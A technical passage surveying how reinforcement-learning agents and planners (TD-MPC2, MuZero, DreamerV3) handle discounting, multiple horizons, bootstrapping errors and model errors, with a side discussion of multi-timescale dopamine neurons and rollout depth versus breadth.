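*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* first tested the method in Pathworld, where the agent makes a single choice among paths. Path i is i² steps long and ends in a reward of i. Each episode has a hidden hazard drawn from the distribution in Sozou's derivation, with an average of 0.05. The hyperbolic agent estimated the paths' values with a mean squared error of 0.002, against 0.566 for the best single γ, but an agent with a γ of 0.975 still picked the right path. The hyperbolic agent's advantage in accuracy also depended on its belief about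 the hazard. When its k was half the true value, its error was 0.814, worse than the best exponential agent's. Since the agent chooses only once, Pathworld can't test how it should update its belief along the way.

The second test used Atari video games and Rainbow, a strong agent based on Q-learning. The researchers gave its network ten outputs on top of shared layers, each estimating values under a different discount factor up to 0.99. An agent that acted on the hyperbolic average of these estimates beat the original Rainbow in 14 of 19 games. Another version learned the same ten sets of values but used just one set, with exponential discounting, to choose its actions. It did about as well, with no significant difference. The benefit therefore seems to have come from learning several horizons as an auxiliary task, an extra prediction problem that improves the shared layers, and not from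 choosing actions by hyperbolic discounting.

The gain from the auxiliary task varied by game. Across all 60 games, the exponential version scored higher than Rainbow in 39, lower in 18 and the same in 3. Its score rose from about 11,800 to 65,000 in Seaquest but fell from about 21,600 to 900 in Private Eye. Each result is based on only three training runs.

The Atari test provides little evidence about hyperbolic choice itself. Atari games involve little of the uncertain risk that would make a hyperbolic curve useful, and the approximation was rough. The multi-horizon agents' listed settings are k = 0.01 and a largest discount factor of 0.99. Any mixture of such factors loses at least 1% of its weight per step, whereas the true hyperbola never loses more than 1%. Every finite mixture of exponentials similarly falls faster than a hyperbola at long delays. *Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant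 Future* (Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko, 2017) describes the economist Martin Weitzman's result that a mixture of exponentials eventually discounts the far future at the lowest rate it contains. Here, the mixture eventually behaves like a single exponential with γ = 0.99.

An agent with many value functions can also choose among horizons instead of averaging them into a fixed curve. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small network to weight ten value functions differently in each state, with the undiscounted return as its target. Their agent faced three grid-world tasks in turn. In separate tests with a single γ, the best effective horizon was 16 to 32 steps for gathering scattered items, but 128 steps for a task with a large prize that disappears after a time limit. The agent using all ten value functions adapted to each switch between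 tasks and always learned to reach the prize in time. Its weights were less reliable, settling on a well-performing discount factor in four runs of the prize task and favouring worse ones in five. The method has so far been tried only with tables of values, not with large networks.

### Dopamine neurons with different discount factors

Animals may use a similar set of horizons. Many dopamine neurons signal a reward prediction error, the gap between the value an animal expected and the value it now expects or receives. Bootstrapping uses the same quantity to correct a value function. When an unexpected smell predicts a reward, the size of a neuron's response should therefore reflect the reward's discounted value.

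Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, measured discounting in single neurons. They trained eight mice to associate four smells with water that came after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. Some of the 50 neurons they analysed responded strongly only to the smell for the shortest delay, while the responses of others declined gradually as the delay grew. An exponential curve fitted the responses of individual neurons better than a hyperbolic one. The neurons' discount factors averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. At the average, a reward loses half its weight in 1.2 seconds, compared with about 0.7 seconds at one standard deviation below and 2.6 seconds at one above.

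The differences seem to be partly intrinsic to the cells. The researchers recorded 43 of the neurons in a second task, in which the mice moved along a virtual corridor towards a reward, and their discount factors in the two tasks had a correlation of 0.45. In rats, *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* (2024) found that dopamine signals in different parts of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, also work over different time horizons.

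Values computed with several discount factors carry information about when rewards arrive that a value computed with only one loses. A value of 3.75 at γ = 0.5 could mean a reward of 3.75 now or 15 in two steps. If the value at γ = 0.9 is 12.15, only the second is possible. Masset and colleagues applied the same principle to the neurons' responses and recovered roughly when the mice expected the water.

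Averaging the exponential discount curves of many neurons would give a roughly hyperbolic curve, and Masset and colleagues suggest that this is how hyperbolic discounting arises in an animal's behaviour. Their experiments don't test this directly, because the mice never chose between a sooner and a later reward. The researchers estimated each animal's discounting from how much it licked in anticipation of the water, and found no correlation with the discounting of its neurons.

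## How planners with learned models value what lies beyond their rollouts

A discount curve sets how much a later reward counts, but an agent also has to predict that the reward will come. Planners with learned models simulate only a short stretch of the future and use a value function to estimate the value of what follows. How much a distant outcome affects their choices therefore depends largely on how accurate that function is.

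### One decision, step by step

Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, describe a planner for simulated robots that makes each decision in five steps:

1. It encodes the observation. A neural network turns the readings from the robot's joints and sensors into a list of 512 numbers, the latent state.
2. It draws 512 candidate action sequences, each three steps long. A learned policy suggests some of them, and the rest are random.
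3. For each sequence, its model predicts the reward and the next latent state at every step. The model never reconstructs the sensor readings.
4. It adds up the discounted rewards and appends the value function's estimate for everything later.
5. It keeps the 64 best sequences, draws new ones close to them and repeats the process, for six rounds with most robots. It then carries out the first action and starts again from the next observation.

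The score in the fourth step is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³Q(z₃, a₃),

where Q(z₃, a₃) is the estimated return from taking action a₃ in the simulated state z₃. Suppose the robot earns 1 at every step and γ is 0.99. The three simulated rewards then contribute 2.97 to the score. The value function, if accurate, gives an estimate of 100, which contributes the other 97.03.

MuZero, which DeepMind built for board games and Atari, uses a tree search instead of fixed-length sequences. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes how each simulation starts from the encoded current state and follows actions that look valuable or that the search has rarely tried. When the simulation reaches a state outside the tree, the search adds that state and the network estimates its value. The search then updates the value of every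 action on the path using the discounted simulated rewards plus this estimate. After 50 simulations in Atari, or 800 in a board game, the agent picks an action, and is more likely to pick one the search tried more often.

DreamerV3 simulates only during training. Its 15-step rollouts start from remembered situations, and both the policy and the value function learn from the results (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*). When the agent chooses an action, all of its foresight is therefore already in its policy network.

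### n-step returns and λ-returns

The score that TD-MPC2 gives a plan is an example of an n-step return, which adds up n rewards and then bootstraps:

Gₙ = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₙ),

where V(sₙ) is the value function's estimate for the state after n steps. The same formula supplies targets for training the value function, with either observed or simulated rewards. A larger n makes the target depend less on the current estimate, which may be wrong. On the other hand, a sum of many rewards is noisier. Rewards from old experience also reflect what the agent did then, which may be worse than what it would do now.

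The λ-return avoids choosing a single n by averaging over all of them. For a 15-step rollout it is

(1−λ)(G₁ + λG₂ + λ²G₃ + … + λ¹³G₁₄) + λ¹⁴G₁₅,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 only the one-step return counts, and at λ = 1 only the 15-step return does. DreamerV3 uses λ = 0.95, which gives the one-step return 5% of the weight and the 15-step return 49%. In practice, the agent computes the average backwards from the end of the rollout:

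Lₜ = rₜ + γ[(1−λ)V(sₜ₊₁) + λLₜ₊₁].

At the last simulated state, L is simply the value estimate. DreamerV3 also multiplies the part in square brackets by a prediction of whether the episode continues, so that no value comes from beyond its end. (Some methods for training language models have a λ too.)

### The settings of three agents

| Agent | Simulated steps when acting | Simulated steps in training | γ | Target for the value function |
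|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero, Atari | Varies (50 simulations) | 5 | 0.997 | 10 observed rewards, then the search's value estimate |
| MuZero, board games | Varies (800 simulations) | 5 | 1 | Final result of the game |
| DreamerV3 | None | 15 | 0.997 | λ-return over the rollout, λ = 0.95 |
| TD-MPC2 | 3 | 3 | 0.95 to 0.995 | 1 observed reward, then the value estimate |

Two of these settings are easy to misread. Hafner and colleagues give a horizon of 16 in their main text and 15 in their list of settings, probably because 15 steps connect 16 states. In TD-MPC2, the parameter λ, set to 0.5, halves the weight of the model's training errors with each further simulated step and is unrelated to λ-returns.

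TD-MPC2 sets its discount factor, γ, so that the effective horizon is one fifth of the episode length, with a minimum of 20 steps and a maximum of 200. For a common set of robot tasks with 500 decisions per episode, this gives a γ of 0.99. At the start of such an episode, a reward at the end has less than 1% of the weight of an immediate reward.

Recent papers still use these agents as reference points. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranks TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) presents DreamerV3 as representative of agents that learn inside a model. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) adds a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, to DreamerV3.

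### How little of the weight a rollout covers

If the reward is the same at every step, a rollout of H steps covers a share of 1 − γᴴ of the total weight. For DreamerV3's 15 steps at γ = 0.997, that is

1 − 0.997¹⁵ = 0.044.

Only about 4% of the weight falls inside the rollout, and the value function supplies the other 96%. Averaging with λ = 0.95 lowers the rollout's share to 3.2%, because some of the averaged returns switch to the value function's estimate before the rollout ends. TD-MPC2's three-step rollout covers 3% of the weight at γ = 0.99.

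MuZero's search can go deeper, but each simulation adds at most one new state. Even if all 50 simulations in an Atari game extended a single line of play, they would cover 14% of the total weight on future rewards. In board games the only reward is the final result, so a line of play that stops before the end of the game gets its entire score from the value function.

How much a rollout matters to a particular choice depends only on the differences between actions, so these percentages don't measure it. If one action makes a robot fall over within three steps, a three-step rollout may show most of what the agent needs to know. But when two actions look the same for 15 steps and lead to different places after 300, a 15-step rollout doesn't help the agent choose between them, and the choice depends entirely on the value function.

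Tests on MuZero suggest that search helps it more in Go than in Atari. In Atari, the trained agent still played well with a single simulation, which amounts to following its policy network. Scores rose slightly with more simulations and levelled off at around 100. In Go, the agent kept getting stronger with much longer searches than in training. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the difference arose because the Atari model was less accurate. Model inaccuracy also affects how long a rollout should be.

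An agent with a high γ and an accurate model of the next 15 steps can therefore still neglect a reward 300 steps away if its value function fails to predict it. Such an agent is myopic because its forecast is wrong. A value function can go wrong over such delays in several ways.

### When rewards are rare

Before an agent has received any reward, a value of zero everywhere fits all its experience. After the first reward, one-step bootstrapping raises the estimate for the state just before it, then for the state before that. If the agent replays its experience in the order it happened, each pass moves the information back one step, so a reward 1,000 steps away takes 1,000 passes to affect the first decision, or 100 with ten-step returns. Neural networks can reduce the number of passes by generalising between similar states, though they can also generalise wrongly.

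DreamerV3's value function estimates the return that the current policy would get, which may be far below what a better policy could get from the same state. If the current policy never reaches the distant reward, an estimate of zero is correct for that policy. The agent then needs to explore more, and a more accurate value function would not help.

MuZero may have missed rewards in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge because they lay beyond its rollouts. The first reward in this game comes only after a long series of correct moves. MuZero scored 0, against a human score of 4,753, although its median score across 57 Atari games was about 20 times the human level. DreamerV3 scored 1,852 in Montezuma's Revenge. It is unclear from these scores whether MuZero failed to find the rewards or failed to learn from them.

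DreamerV3's best-known result, collecting diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples, involves even longer delays. An episode lasts up to 36,000 steps, or 30 minutes. Experienced players need about 20 minutes to get a diamond, and at γ = 0.997 a reward that far away is weighted at less than 10⁻³¹ of an immediate one. The agent's effective horizon is only about 17 seconds. The task is learnable because the environment gives a reward of 1 for each of 12 items, starting with a log and ending with the diamond, so the next reward is usually much closer than the diamond.

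All ten agents that Hafner and colleagues trained on the task found at least one diamond during training, but by the end they were finding diamonds in only 0.4% of episodes. *TransDreamerV3* suggests that the agent's network may lack long-term memory. The low discount factor is another possible cause. The benchmark gives equal credit for every item, no matter when the agent gets it, so by that standard the discount factor makes the agent myopic. Hafner and colleagues ran the agent with its default settings, so their experiment doesn't test one explanation against the other.

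### How bootstrapping errors build up

Each bootstrapped target contains the value function's own error, which then passes into the estimate for an earlier state. Suppose that every n-step target adds a new error of ε in the same direction. The total error e then satisfies e = ε + γⁿe, which gives

e = ε/(1 − γⁿ).

At γ = 0.997, one-step targets multiply the error by 333, while ten-step targets multiply it by only 34. With one-step targets, a bias of 0.01 per step therefore grows to 3.3. Real errors vary in sign and partly cancel, but choosing the action with the highest estimate tends to favor overestimates. TD-MPC2 counters this by training five value functions and building each target from the lower estimate of two chosen at random.

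Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested this build-up in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, using a task modelled on a combination lock. The lock has between 256 and 4,096 states in a row, each with two actions. The right action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the end, and γ is 1. The agents learned from stored data that covered all states and actions evenly, so they did not need to explore.

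The researchers compared Q-learning with one-step targets and with 64-step targets. The correct values are the same for both, but in the longest lock, information from the end passes through about 4,096 bootstraps with one-step targets and only 64 with 64-step targets. As the lock got longer, the success rate of the one-step version fell faster. Its value estimates also had much larger errors, which grew with distance from the goal.

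Both versions had similar errors when compared with their own training targets. The usual training loss can therefore be low even when the values of distant outcomes are badly wrong. Larger networks and lower learning rates improved the one-step version only a little.

### Tests on long robot tasks

Park and colleagues then turned to simulated robots. The agents learned only from recordings of up to a billion steps, in which scripted robots moved without a particular goal. The four tasks were arranging eight cubes with a robot arm, solving a puzzle with 20 buttons, solving another with 24, and walking a humanoid robot through a large maze. All four tasks used γ = 0.999.

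The table gives success rates with a billion steps of data. The one-step and multi-step agents differed only in the length of their targets, and the multi-step targets covered 25 steps in the puzzles and 50 with the cubes. The third agent didn't use a value function. It imitated the recordings with two policies, one choosing a subgoal and the other moving towards it. SHARSA, the paper's own method, proposes 32 subgoals, picks the one with the highest value and learns those values from multi-step targets.

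| Task | One-step targets | Multi-step targets | Imitation with subgoals | SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-button puzzle | 16% | 71% | 5% | 96% |
| 24-button puzzle | 16% | 36% | 4% | 71% |
| Eight cubes | 0% | 0% | 27% | 21% |

More data didn't help the one-step agent on the 20-button puzzle. It succeeded 17% of the time with a million steps of data and 16% with a billion, and nearly all of its successes were on one of the five test goals. The researchers also tried nine other changes, including networks with up to 591 million parameters, but none helped as much overall as shortening the horizon. The standard methods generally improved with more data on versions of the tasks with fewer objects, so the recorded data was probably not the problem.

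A fifth of the way through training in the maze, the one-step agent succeeded 5% of the time and the multi-step agent 82%. A method that learns long-run values without bootstrapping reached 62% at the same point, which is consistent with bootstrapping causing much of the one-step agent's difficulty.

The cube task shows that accurate values aren't always enough. Agents that used longer targets alone still had a 0% success rate, and only agents that used subgoals ever succeeded. Park and colleagues argue that a policy network can fail even with a perfect value function, because the link between a distant goal and the right next movement is too complicated for the network to learn.

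None of the agents in this study planned with a learned model, and Park and colleagues left such agents for future work. The results still matter for planners because their value functions also learn by bootstrapping. Counting the bootstraps in one effective horizon gives a rough comparison. The one-step robot agent has 1,000, and the multi-step versions have 20 to 40. MuZero in Atari has about 33, DreamerV3 has about 31, and TD-MPC2 has 100 at γ = 0.99. By this count, TD-MPC2 is the most exposed of the three planners to errors from bootstrapping, although its horizon is also the shortest.

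Longer targets computed from recordings rely on the assumption that the recorded actions were close to the best ones over short stretches. Targets computed from simulated steps, as in DreamerV3, avoid that assumption but depend on the model.

### Small differences between actions

Even a fairly accurate value function can fail to separate a good action from a bad one. Suppose a reward of 1 is d steps away, and a wrong action only delays it by one step. The right action is worth γᵈ and the wrong one γᵈ⁺¹, so the gap between them is

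γᵈ(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.997, the gap is 0.0022 when the reward is 100 steps away and 0.00015 when it is 1,000 steps away. For a reward 1,000 steps away, raising the discount factor widens the gap only until γ reaches about 0.999, where the gap is 0.00037. An error of 0.001 in comparing the two actions would hide a gap that small. One such mistake barely reduces the agent's return, but an agent that can't tell forwards from backwards at any step may never reach the reward.

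Changing the scale on which the agent compares values can help. Park and colleagues found that a training loss designed for probabilities usually worked better than squared error, because it is more sensitive to small differences between low values. When training the policy, they also compared actions by log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p). On that scale, the gap in the example levels off at about 0.003, however far away the reward is. During its search, MuZero similarly stretches the values it has found so far to fill the range from 0 to 1. This makes small gaps count for more, but it enlarges any errors in them by the same factor.

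### Forecasting many steps at once

A value function combines two predictions, where the agent will go and how much reward it will find there. If the value of a state is too low, the number alone doesn't reveal which prediction was wrong. The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, keeps them apart. For each pair of states it stores M(s, s′), the discounted number of times the agent can expect to be in s′ if it starts in s and follows its current policy. An agent can learn it by bootstrapping:

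M(s, s′) = (1 if s = s′, otherwise 0) + γ × the average of M(next state, s′).

The value of s is then the sum of M(s, s′) times the reward in s′, over all states s′.

The agent from earlier alternates between rooms A and B, with γ = 0.8. Starting in A, its discounted number of visits is 2.78 for A and 2.22 for B. Multiplying these counts by the payments gives the same values as before, 27.8 for always pressing red (10 in A) and 24.4 for always pressing blue (11 in B). If the payment for blue rises to 13, its value becomes 28.9 and the agent can switch at once. An agent with an ordinary value function would have to relearn its estimates. The visit counts depend on the policy, so they stay valid here only because both buttons lead to the same movements.

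A table of state pairs is impossible for a robot with continuous joint angles. *Generative Temporal Difference Learning for Infinite-Horizon Prediction* (Janner, Mordatch and Levine, 2020) replaces the table with a γ-model, a neural network that generates samples of future states. A γ-model predicts the state after a random delay, rather than the next state as an ordinary model does. The delay is one step with probability 1−γ, two steps with probability γ(1−γ), and so on, so the probability of each delay is proportional to its discount weight. The value of an action is then the average reward over the sampled states, divided by 1−γ.

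The γ-model learns by bootstrapping on states instead of values. With probability 1−γ, its training target is the next state the agent observed. Otherwise, the target is a state the model generates from that next state. The trained model can sample distant future states in one pass, but the samples don't show how many steps away they are. Janner and colleagues argue that a planner doesn't need this information, because the sampling has already applied the discount.

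Training a γ-model with a very high discount factor is hard, so the agent can also chain several predictions from a model with a lower one. To reach a target discount factor Γ with a model trained at γ, it gives the nth prediction in the chain a weight of

(1 − Γ)(Γ − γ)ⁿ⁻¹/(1 − γ)ⁿ.

Covering 95% of the weight at Γ = 0.99 takes 299 predictions from an ordinary one-step model, 29 from a γ-model trained at 0.9, and 5 from one trained at 0.98.

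A γ-model is also subject to the errors that affect value functions. Most of the error builds up while the agent chains predictions together if γ is low, as in an ordinary rollout, and during training, through bootstrapping, if γ is high. The designer can choose any balance between the two, but Janner and colleagues conclude that no setting eliminates the error.

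## When a shorter horizon gives better plans

Learned models contain errors, so planning further ahead with one can produce a worse plan. Designers therefore sometimes give an agent a lower discount factor or shorter rollouts than its objective calls for. When data is limited, such an agent can perform better even on the original objective.

### How model errors grow and why planners find them

A model usually learns from real states, but during a rollout it has to work from its own earlier predictions. Each prediction adds a new error and carries the old ones forward. Suppose that every step adds an error of 0.01 and that the environment multiplies existing errors by L. After H steps the total error is

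0.01 × (1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹).

At L = 0.9, as with a ball settling at the bottom of a bowl, the total error never exceeds 0.1. At L = 1.1, as with a pole tipping over, it is 0.16 after 10 steps and 11.6 after 50. The predictions may also drift into states unlike the training data, where the model is even less reliable.

Planning makes the problem worse. A planner picks the plan with the highest predicted return, which may be high because the plan is good or because the model overestimates it. Suppose a planner starts from 512 candidate plans, as TD-MPC2 does, and one is worth 10 while the other 511 are worth 8. If the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the 511 estimates is about 11 on average, so the planner usually picks one of those plans and gets 8. In practice the errors are correlated because they come from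 the same model, but one large error can be enough to mislead the planner. For example, if the model predicts that a robot can walk through a certain wall, every plan that uses this shortcut looks good.

*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses the term planner overfitting for behaviour that exploits a model's errors in this way. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on 40,000 recorded episodes of Lunar Lander, a simple spacecraft-landing game. They then trained policy networks of different sizes entirely inside the model. Larger networks kept scoring higher in the model, but scores in the actual game fell once the network had more than about 250 hidden units.

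### A bound on the loss

In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) worked out how far ahead an agent should plan with a model it has estimated from data. The objective has a discount factor γ_eval, and the planner uses its own discount factor γ, which may be lower. The agent observes the result of each action in each state n times, estimates the transition probabilities, and adopts the policy that is best in the estimated model under γ. The planning loss is the largest gap, across all states, between the value of this policy and the value of the best policy, both measured in the real environment under γ_eval.

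If the agent knows the rewards and they lie between 0 and R, then with probability at least 1−δ,

loss ≤ R(γ_eval − γ)/((1−γ_eval)(1−γ)) + (2R/(1−γ)²) × √(ln(2SAN/δ)/(2n)).

S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. N is the number of policies that are optimal for at least one set of transition probabilities, given the rewards and γ.

The formula is easier to read in terms of effective horizons. With R = 1, H = 1/(1−γ) and H_eval = 1/(1−γ_eval), it becomes

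loss ≤ (H_eval − H) + 2εH²,

where ε is the square-root term. The first part is the cost of neglecting later rewards, and it falls to zero as γ approaches γ_eval. The second is the cost of errors in the model. It grows with the square of the horizon, because the errors add up over about H steps and each can misjudge a future worth up to H. Four times as much data cuts ε in half.

The table applies the formula to a problem with 10 states, 2 actions, γ_eval = 0.99 and δ = 0.05. It sets N to 1,024, the total number of policies.

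| Planning γ | Cost of neglecting later rewards | Cost of model errors, n = 10,000 | Bound, n = 10,000 | Bound, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98 | 0.2 | 98.2 | 98.0 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 5.2 | 95.2 | 90.5 |
| 0.95 | 80 | 20.9 | 100.9 | 82.1 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 522 | 522 | 52.2 |

The bound is lowest near γ = 0.9 with 10,000 observations of each action in each state, and just below γ = 0.99 with a million.

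Jiang and colleagues explain the benefit of a low γ mainly through N. At γ = 0 only one policy can be optimal, the one that takes the highest immediate reward in each state (assuming no ties). As γ rises, more policies could be optimal, and a planner with little data is more likely to pick one that looks good only in its model. In the formula, however, N is inside a logarithm. Raising N from 1 to 1,024 makes the second part of the bound only 1.4 times as large here, while raising γ from 0.5 to 0.99 makes it 2,500 times as large through H² alone.

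### What the bound leaves open

No policy in this example can lose more than 100, so a bound of 95 rules out very little and a bound of 522 rules out nothing. The γ that minimises the bound may also differ from the γ that minimises the actual loss.

The bound is loose partly because its first part ignores the structure of the problem. Suppose a website chooses which advert to show, and the choice has no effect on who visits next. Planning with γ = 0 then loses nothing, but the first part of the bound is still 99. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari looked for features of a problem that limit the loss from a short horizon when the model is accurate.

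*On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) extended that work to inaccurate models. Its bound depends on how much the agent's actions change what happens next and on how much better some states are than others. The bound is tighter than the 2015 one when the estimated model is good enough. But a designer can't calculate it in advance, because that requires the true model.

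### Discounting as regularization

Experiments show more convincingly than the bound that a shorter horizon can help. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with 10 states, 2 actions and γ_eval = 0.99. The agent estimated its model from 5 to 50 episodes of ten random actions each. On average, the best planning discount factor was between 0.4 and 0.65, and it rose with the amount of data. Even with the most data, about 25 observations per action and state, the formula above is lowest at γ = 0. The bound therefore correctly implies that less data calls for a shorter horizon, but it would have been a poor way to choose γ.

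Cross-validation worked better. The researchers split the data into three parts, planned with a model built from two of them, and scored the resulting policy in a model built from the third. They rotated the parts and kept the γ with the highest average score. At every amount of data, this performed nearly as well as the best fixed γ for that amount, which no single value of γ did. A weakness of the method is that a model built from only a few observations makes the world look less random than it is and can favour a short-sighted policy.

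Lowering γ is a form of regularization, the general term for restricting a learning system so that it doesn't fit noise in its data. The link is easy to see in the target that an agent uses for one-step bootstrapping:

r + γV(s′) = r + γ_eval V(s′) − (γ_eval − γ)V(s′).

The last term pulls large value estimates towards zero, much as common regularization methods do with a network's weights. *POMRL* cites a 2020 paper by Amit, Meir and Ciosek, *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, for this view of discounting. Lefebvre and Durand consider that paper's bounds loose too.

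Other restrictions have similar effects. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* tested planners that assume they will take a random action some fraction of the time, which makes their plans less likely to depend on a particular error in the model. On random problems like those above, a moderate amount of assumed randomness worked best, and the ideal amount fell as the model improved. The curves nearly mirrored those for γ. The researchers suggest that random actions may shorten the horizon indirectly by making later states harder to predict.

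A planner that uses γ = 0.5 when its objective has a discount factor of 0.99 is myopic, but its designer chose the lower value because the model's forecasts are poor. The method is crude because it reduces the weight of all rewards at a given delay by the same proportion, including those the model predicts well.

As the model improves, the designer can raise γ again. *POMRL* studied an agent that faced 15 related tasks in a row and saw each action in each state only five times per task. The agent combined these observations with the average of its models from earlier tasks. At first, its best planning discount factor was below 0.5. As tasks accumulated, the best value rose above 0.7, still well below the 0.99 used in the objective. When the tasks had little in common, earlier experience helped less and the best value stayed near 0.5.

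The researchers also tried two rules for raising γ automatically, one of them based on their own version of the planning-loss bound. Both did better than planning with 0.99 throughout, and both eventually outperformed the best single γ chosen in hindsight. The researchers had to manually add a starting value of 0.25 to 0.5 to the output of the rule based on the bound, because the bound is uninformative when data is scarce.

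A lower discount factor can also work better when observations are noisy. Lefebvre and Durand trained agents to balance a pole on a cart, using five discount factors from 0 to 0.98 and three levels of sensor noise. Without noise, 0.98 worked best. With moderate noise, a lower discount factor could do better, and with heavy noise no agent learned the task. These agents learned a policy without a model, so the result is more about noisy training and partial information than errors in rollouts.

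### Matching rollout length to the model

Unlike lowering γ, shortening a rollout does not reduce the weight on later rewards if a value function estimates them. The best length then depends on whether the model or the value function more accurately predicts the rewards after a given step.

Rollouts can be kept short by starting them in many different places. Janner and colleagues did this in 2019 with branched rollouts, in which the agent stores the real states it has visited, picks one, and simulates a few steps from there. In a 1,000-step episode, a rollout from the beginning needs 900 chained predictions to reach step 900, but a branched rollout can start from a real state at step 900 and chain only five. The simulated experience then covers the whole episode, though only around states the agent has already reached. DreamerV3's training rollouts work in a similar way.

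A fixed length is a compromise if the model is accurate in some places and poor in others. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, let the length vary by state. Their agent learns a second function, E(s, h), which estimates the total model error over h steps from state s. The error of a single step is the distance between the predicted next state and the real one, and the agent learns the total by bootstrapping:

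E(s, h) = error of this step + γE(s′, h−1).

The agent then calculates a value estimate for every rollout length from 0 to a maximum and averages them, with weights proportional to exp(−E(s, h)/τ). The parameter τ sets how sharply the weights fall as the error grows. If the maximum is three steps, τ is 1, and the model makes an error of about 1 per step, the weights for lengths 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%, so the agent mostly uses its value function. If the model is perfect, each length gets 25%. The agent uses the averaged estimate to train its value function, not to search for a plan when it acts.

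Xiao and colleagues illustrate the method with a four-room maze and a model that was perfect in three rooms and completely wrong in the fourth. With a fixed rollout length, the agent's learning diverged. The adaptive agent used longer rollouts where the model was accurate, and it outperformed both the fixed-length agent and one that learned without a model. The maze is an ideal case for the method because the model's errors are all in one room. Measuring error as a distance between states can also mislead, since a large error in a detail that doesn't affect reward shortens the rollout as much as an equally large error that does.

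Some more recent agents, including TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3, still keep their rollouts at a fixed length. *Improving planning and MBRL with temporally-extended actions* (2025) reduces the number of steps in another way, by letting the planner choose how long to hold each action as well as which action to take. Simulators often use very small time steps to stay accurate, so even a simple task can require a long sequence of decisions. At 0.02 seconds per step, a ten-second manoeuvre takes 500 decisions, but only 20 if the planner holds each action for half a second.

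If a learned model can predict the result of a held action with a single prediction, the rollout also chains together fewer predictions, though each covers more time and may be less accurate. Holding actions therefore shortens the search without shortening the future it covers, which neither a lower γ nor a shorter rollout can do.

### Depth or breadth on a fixed budget

A planner with a perfect model may still have to limit its depth because simulation takes time. If it has time for 12 simulated steps, it can run 12 rollouts of one step or three rollouts of four steps.

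In *Some and Done?*, Chen, Jensen and Mattar (2024) studied this choice as a model of human planning. Their agent faces a tree of possible futures with a reward at every node. It chooses the first action, and chance determines every later step. Each rollout follows a random path and returns a noisy total reward.

When a rollout takes one-twentieth as long as a real action, the agent gets the most reward per unit of time by running only a few rollouts before it acts. Running more than ten was worthwhile only when simulation took little time and the tree was deep. A few rollouts are enough because paths that share their early steps have similar total rewards, so one rollout gives information about many other paths. When each complete path instead had an independent reward, the agent needed many more rollouts and got much less reward per unit of time in large trees.

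Many shallow rollouts worked better than fewer deep ones when the budget of simulated steps was small, but worse when it was large. Suppose each node leads to three others. After the right first action, a rollout reaches a particular node at the second level one time in three, but one at the fourth level only one time in 27. The agent therefore gains more from checking the early nodes several times before it looks further.

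A later preprint on the same theory, *Rational decisions in multi-step environments with few rollouts*, adds two experiments with people. Participants earned reward at a higher rate when they used few rollouts, and they adjusted the depth of their simulations to the mental resources they had.

Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote (2022), in *Deep imagination is a close to optimal policy for planning*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Their agent has a fixed number of samples to spread over an infinitely large tree and must place them all before it sees any results. In the basic version, each sample reveals whether a node is worth +1 or −1, which are equally likely, and an unsampled node has an expected value of 0. The agent then picks the best path and can follow it exactly. With six samples, its options include the following.

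| Where the six samples go | Expected total of the best path |
|---|---|
| Six different first steps | 0.97 |
| Two first steps, then two options after each | 1.19 |
| Two separate paths of three steps | 0.94 |

With 1,000 samples, long paths do much better. Two paths of 500 steps have an expected best total of about 12.6, because the totals of long paths vary more and the agent keeps the higher one. A tree that branches in two at every node uses up its samples by the ninth level, so its best total can't exceed 9. Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote found that sampling only one or two options per node and going deep was best in most of the conditions they tested. Breadth was slightly better when good nodes were rare and samples were few. It was also better at low discount factors, because rewards far down the tree then count for little. In the tests with discounting, depth was better when γ was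 above 0.9.

The main difference between the two models is whether the agent or chance determines the later steps. An agent that chooses them can go straight to any good node it has found, but if chance determines them, a good node far down the tree is of little use because the agent will probably never reach it. Noise also matters, because Chen and colleagues give the agent noisy rewards, so it can learn from visiting the same node again, whereas a single sample in the other model reveals a node's expected reward exactly. In the basic version of both models, the rewards at individual nodes are independent and paths that share early steps have similar totals, so correlation between paths doesn't explain the disagreement, even though the 2022 paper describes its rewards as independent.

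The argument for planning further ahead also assumes that the agent's transition model is correct. If each step had a 1% chance of differing from the prediction, the agent would complete a 500-step path as planned only 0.7% of the time. Choosing the path with the highest predicted total could also lead to planner overfitting, in which the agent picks a path because errors in the model inflate its total.

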